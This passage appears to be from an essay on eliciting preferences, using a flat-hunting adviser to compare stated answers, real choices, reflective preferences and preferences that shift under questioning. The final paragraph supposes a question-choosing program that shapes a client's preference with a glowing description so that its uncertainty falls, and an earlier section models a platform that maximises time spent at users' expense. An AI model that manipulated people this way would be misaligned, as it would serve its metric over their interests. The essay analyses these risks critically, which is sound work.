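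The method assumes that the hidden traits behind a person's statements are the same ones that link her circumstances to her decision, and that her answers reveal them. The correction fails if something else, such as a family member's wishes, affects both her health and whether she works but not her survey answers. When the statements and the choices come from different people, the method gives only a range for the effect. It also estimates population averages, so an adviser could use it to set the link between S and R but not to tell whether this client is one of the 30%.

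A more detailed model would include a reason why stated preferences and choices disagree. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot learns from pairwise choices using a version of the Bradley–Terry model with a separate number for how much each feature influenced each answer, where zero means the person ignored the feature. If the client picks a quiet flat without looking at the commute, the ordinary model counts her choice as evidence that she doesn't mind commuting, while the modified one leaves its estimate for commuting unchanged. But it is hard to know what she looked at, and an adviser who wrongly assumes she ignored the commute will discard evidence that she doesn't mind it.

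### Cheaper checks and their limits

An adviser who can't build a joint model can still combine questions about what the client prefers with choices between flats. If she says "quiet" and also chooses the quiet flat, the probability that R is "quiet first" rises to 89%. If she says "quiet" but chooses the well-placed flat, the probability is 33%, and he also learns to stop relying on her statements alone. But most interviews can only offer hypothetical choices, which are stated preferences too and may differ from her real choices in the same way as her other answers.

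He could also repeat questions to see how consistent she is. This measures how reliably her answers reflect S, but not whether S agrees with R. With 90% reliability, two answers to the same question match 82% of the time, whether S and R agree for 70% of people or for everyone. A format that produces more consistent answers is also not necessarily more accurate. *Trust me; I know what I am doing*, a study of decisions people make for others, suggests that guided lists of choices may produce more consistent preferences, but leaves open whether the lists measure preferences more accurately.

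Repeating questions is more useful for finding the ones that the respondent hasn't settled. In the kidney study described earlier, Keswani and colleagues also found that people changed their answers more often when they took longer to decide. An adviser has reason to give less weight to slow, changing answers, though a respondent could also give the same mistaken answer quickly every time.

Testing predictions on new data is a stronger check, provided that the data are real choices. A program that has learned S perfectly will predict 90% of new stated answers but only 62% of real choices, while one that has learned R perfectly will predict 80% of real choices. Most of the studies described so far tested their programs on more answers of the kind they had learned from, which can't reveal this difference. Real choices are scarce, however, and one lease isn't enough to tell whether a program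 is right 62% or 80% of the time.

Finally, he can show the client what he has inferred and ask her to correct it. She may notice that he has misunderstood a word or missed the piano. But her correction is another stated answer, so it brings the profile closer to S. Even if the program had correctly learned from her choices that she puts the commute first, she might change that to quiet. Ellis and Huang's participants were no better than chance at telling whether their choices or their written instructions predicted them better, so it would be risky to let her correction overrule everything else. It should do so only if the adviser ought to be following S, and so far he has assumed that he wants R.

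### Which preference should count?

Economists once agreed that choices should take priority over stated preferences. According to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, they assumed that each person's preferences were complete, consistent, unaffected by irrelevant details of the situation, and revealed in choice, and they measured her welfare by those preferences. Relying on choices has clear advantages. The client bears the consequences of her lease, so she has a reason to think about it that she lacks when she answers a questionnaire. Her choice can also reflect things she never put into words. And an adviser who defers to her choices can't replace her judgement with his own by claiming to know what she really wants.

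*Behavioral Welfare Economics* says that people's choices only sometimes promote their welfare, and lists limited attention, inertia and unrealistic optimism among the reasons they may not. For example, some people stay in a scheme if they are enrolled automatically but wouldn't sign up if they had to apply. Their choices reveal opposite preferences in the two cases, though the only difference is which option requires no action.

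Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are preferences revealed?*, separate revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They name five conditions that tend to make the two differ, and renting a flat can involve all of them. The client may renew her lease because that takes no effort (passive choice). She may have to compare dozens of features (complexity), she may never have lived alone (limited personal experience), and she may be looking at an agent's flattering photographs (third-party marketing). She enjoys the view on the day she signs but then has a long commute for years (intertemporal choice).

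The last condition includes present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what happens now. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate it with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A host who relies on the guest's behaviour will refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping that someone takes it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might be the right choice.

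They turn this into a model of an online platform that aims to make its users happy but observes only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stay.

Suppose the thoughtful self gets an average of 2 points from each of the first five items and nothing after that, while each item takes time worth 1 point to her elsewhere. If half of all items appeal to the impulsive self, she stays for one item too many on average, so the session lasts six items and is worth 10 − 6 = 4 points. If the platform raises the share of appealing items to 80%, she stays for four items too many, and the session lasts nine items but is worth only 1 point. At 90%, it would last 14 items and be worth −4 points, so the thoughtful self, who anticipates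 this, doesn't visit at all. A platform that measures preference by time spent would count the longer sessions as improvement until she stopped visiting.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that the thoughtful self's preferences are the person's actual ones; they did not discover this in anyone's behaviour. A critic could reply that the impulsive self enjoys the crisps too, and that a life planned entirely by the thoughtful self would be dull.

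### Preferences that survive reflection

A third candidate is the preference the client would endorse after considering the relevant facts. This can differ from both S and R. She may say "quiet" out of habit, choose the flat by the station because she is tired of searching, and decide after a week of trying both journeys that she would rather have a garden than quiet or a nearby station. An adviser has strong reason to follow this preference, because it is still hers but depends less on haste and ignorance.

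When stated preferences and choices disagree, it is difficult to find out what a person really prefers. Beshears and colleagues list six sources of evidence. Two are choices made under better conditions, either because people had to choose actively or because they had long experience. The other four are patterns across many people, statistical models that allow for mistakes, what people report wanting, and what they prefer once informed. None of these is decisive alone, so Beshears and colleagues propose using them together.

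*Be Happy* questions whether removing biases would leave a definite "true" preference to discover, if biases are as common as behavioural economists believe. An adviser who corrects for impatience, optimism and advertising has to decide how much of each to remove, and may end up replacing the client's preferences with his own. The same article describes dieters who avoid the confectionery aisle and keep biscuits on a high shelf. Behaviour like this gives the adviser firmer evidence of what a client wants. If she asks him not to show her flats above her budget, she is choosing which temptations to face, and he can respect that without a theory of her biases.

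Another approach is to pay people to become informed. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) starts from a standard method in which respondents state the most they would pay for a product, and a random price then determines whether they buy it. Their answers don't affect the price, so they have no reason to misstate their value, but they also have little reason to work out what it is. The paper adds an earlier stage in which respondents predict the average amount that people will state and earn more for better predictions. Respondents can then earn money by learning their own value if it would help them predict other people's answers.

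With enough respondents and a large enough bonus, the method can provably recover the population's average informed value. This works because people keep learning until their remaining errors are unrelated to each other, so the errors cancel out in an average. The result depends on how respondents expect each other to behave. In less favourable cases, the method only guarantees an estimate no worse than one based on respondents' initial beliefs.

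The average also doesn't determine how many people will pay a given price. If everyone values a balcony at $100 a month, nobody will pay $150. If half the population values it at $200 and half at nothing, the average is the same but half will pay. Camara and colleagues prove that no method can give the same guarantee for the number of buyers at a given price. And since the errors cancel only across people, the adviser can't use the method to learn what this client would want if she were informed.

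### Choosing the target first

The adviser has to choose the target before calculating expected information gain, because the formula measures information about a specified variable. The stated question is better for learning S, and the observed choice is better for learning R. Comparing 0.531 bits about one with 0.278 bits about the other doesn't show which preference the adviser should serve.

Targeting both preferences at once isn't neutral either, because the order of questions depends on how noisy each source is, regardless of which preference matters more. The program would start with the stated question, which gains 0.531 bits about the pair, compared with 0.278 for a choice, because people answer it more reliably. It would then switch to a choice, which would gain 0.251 bits, compared with 0.211 for repeating the stated question.

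A preference the client would endorse on reflection is even harder to include. The program can learn about it from her answers only if the designer specifies how the two are related, and no number of ordinary answers or choices can test that assumption. The right target depends on the adviser's purpose, which someone has to decide. The target is R if he wants to forecast whether she will sign, and S if she has hired him to carry out her instructions. If she has asked him to help her live well for the next ten years, R and S may both be insufficient.

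### When asking changes the preference

Even if the target preference is well chosen, it may change during the interview. Bayes' rule combines answers on the assumption that they all concern the same preference, but the respondent may learn something from the options, as the theory of discovered preferences suggests, or come to like an option because she picked it.

Suppose the client has no preference between quiet and lively streets. She answers the first question at random, but choosing an option makes her inclined to stick to it, so each later answer repeats the one before it 80% of the time. The adviser assumes that she came in preferring one or the other and that each answer matches that preference 80% of the time. If she says "quiet" three times, he is 98.5% sure that she came in wanting quiet. If her first answer had been "lively", he could have become equally sure that she came in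 wanting a lively street.

A consistency check would reassure him, because her first three answers will all match 64% of the time, compared with 52% for a client with a fixed type. A quiet flat may suit her well if her new liking for quiet lasts, but if it fades by the time she moves in, he will have based his recommendation on a coin toss.

It is hard to find out how often choosing something changes what a person prefers, because people normally pick things they already like. If someone picks the same option twice, the first choice may have caused the second, or one taste may have caused both. *Does choice change preferences?* describes a large preregistered experiment, with payments that depended on people's decisions, that tested whether people later choose options they had "merely chosen" more often than ones they had "merely rejected". It was designed to find out whether the effect matters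 for economists, who usually assume that preferences cause choices and not the other way round.

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) gave simulated respondents up to 50 pairwise questions and changed their preferences after 10, 20 or 30. Before the change, questions chosen by information gain always led to more accurate predictions than random ones. With five features, they were again more accurate within about 20 questions of the change, even if the respondent had switched to completely new weights. With ten features and a late change, they often did no better than random questions for the rest of the interview, and sometimes worse. The program had chosen each question based on earlier answers, and those answers reflected the respondent's old preferences.

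In another test, the simulated respondents drew slightly different weights for every question. Choosing questions by information gain then had almost no advantage over choosing them at random, although it had kept its advantage when noise affected only the answers. Preferences in these simulations changed independently of the questions, so the results don't show what happens when the questions themselves change preferences.

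An adviser could give less weight to older answers, but he would then also discount useful ones. He also has to decide whether the older preference was the better guide. Keswani and colleagues ask in their kidney study whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, an average or something else. They argue that it depends on why the preference changed, since a considered change of values deserves respect and a change due to fatigue doesn't.

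A further problem would arise if the program could predict how its own questions affect clients' preferences. Suppose a glowing description of quiet streets would leave 95% of clients wanting one, whatever they wanted before. The program's uncertainty about what the client wants now would fall from 1 bit to 0.286, a larger reduction than the honest stated question achieves, but it would have learned nothing about what she wanted when she came in. To prevent this, the designer has to define the target as her preference at a particular time, such as before the first question, and count only what the answers reveal about that preference.
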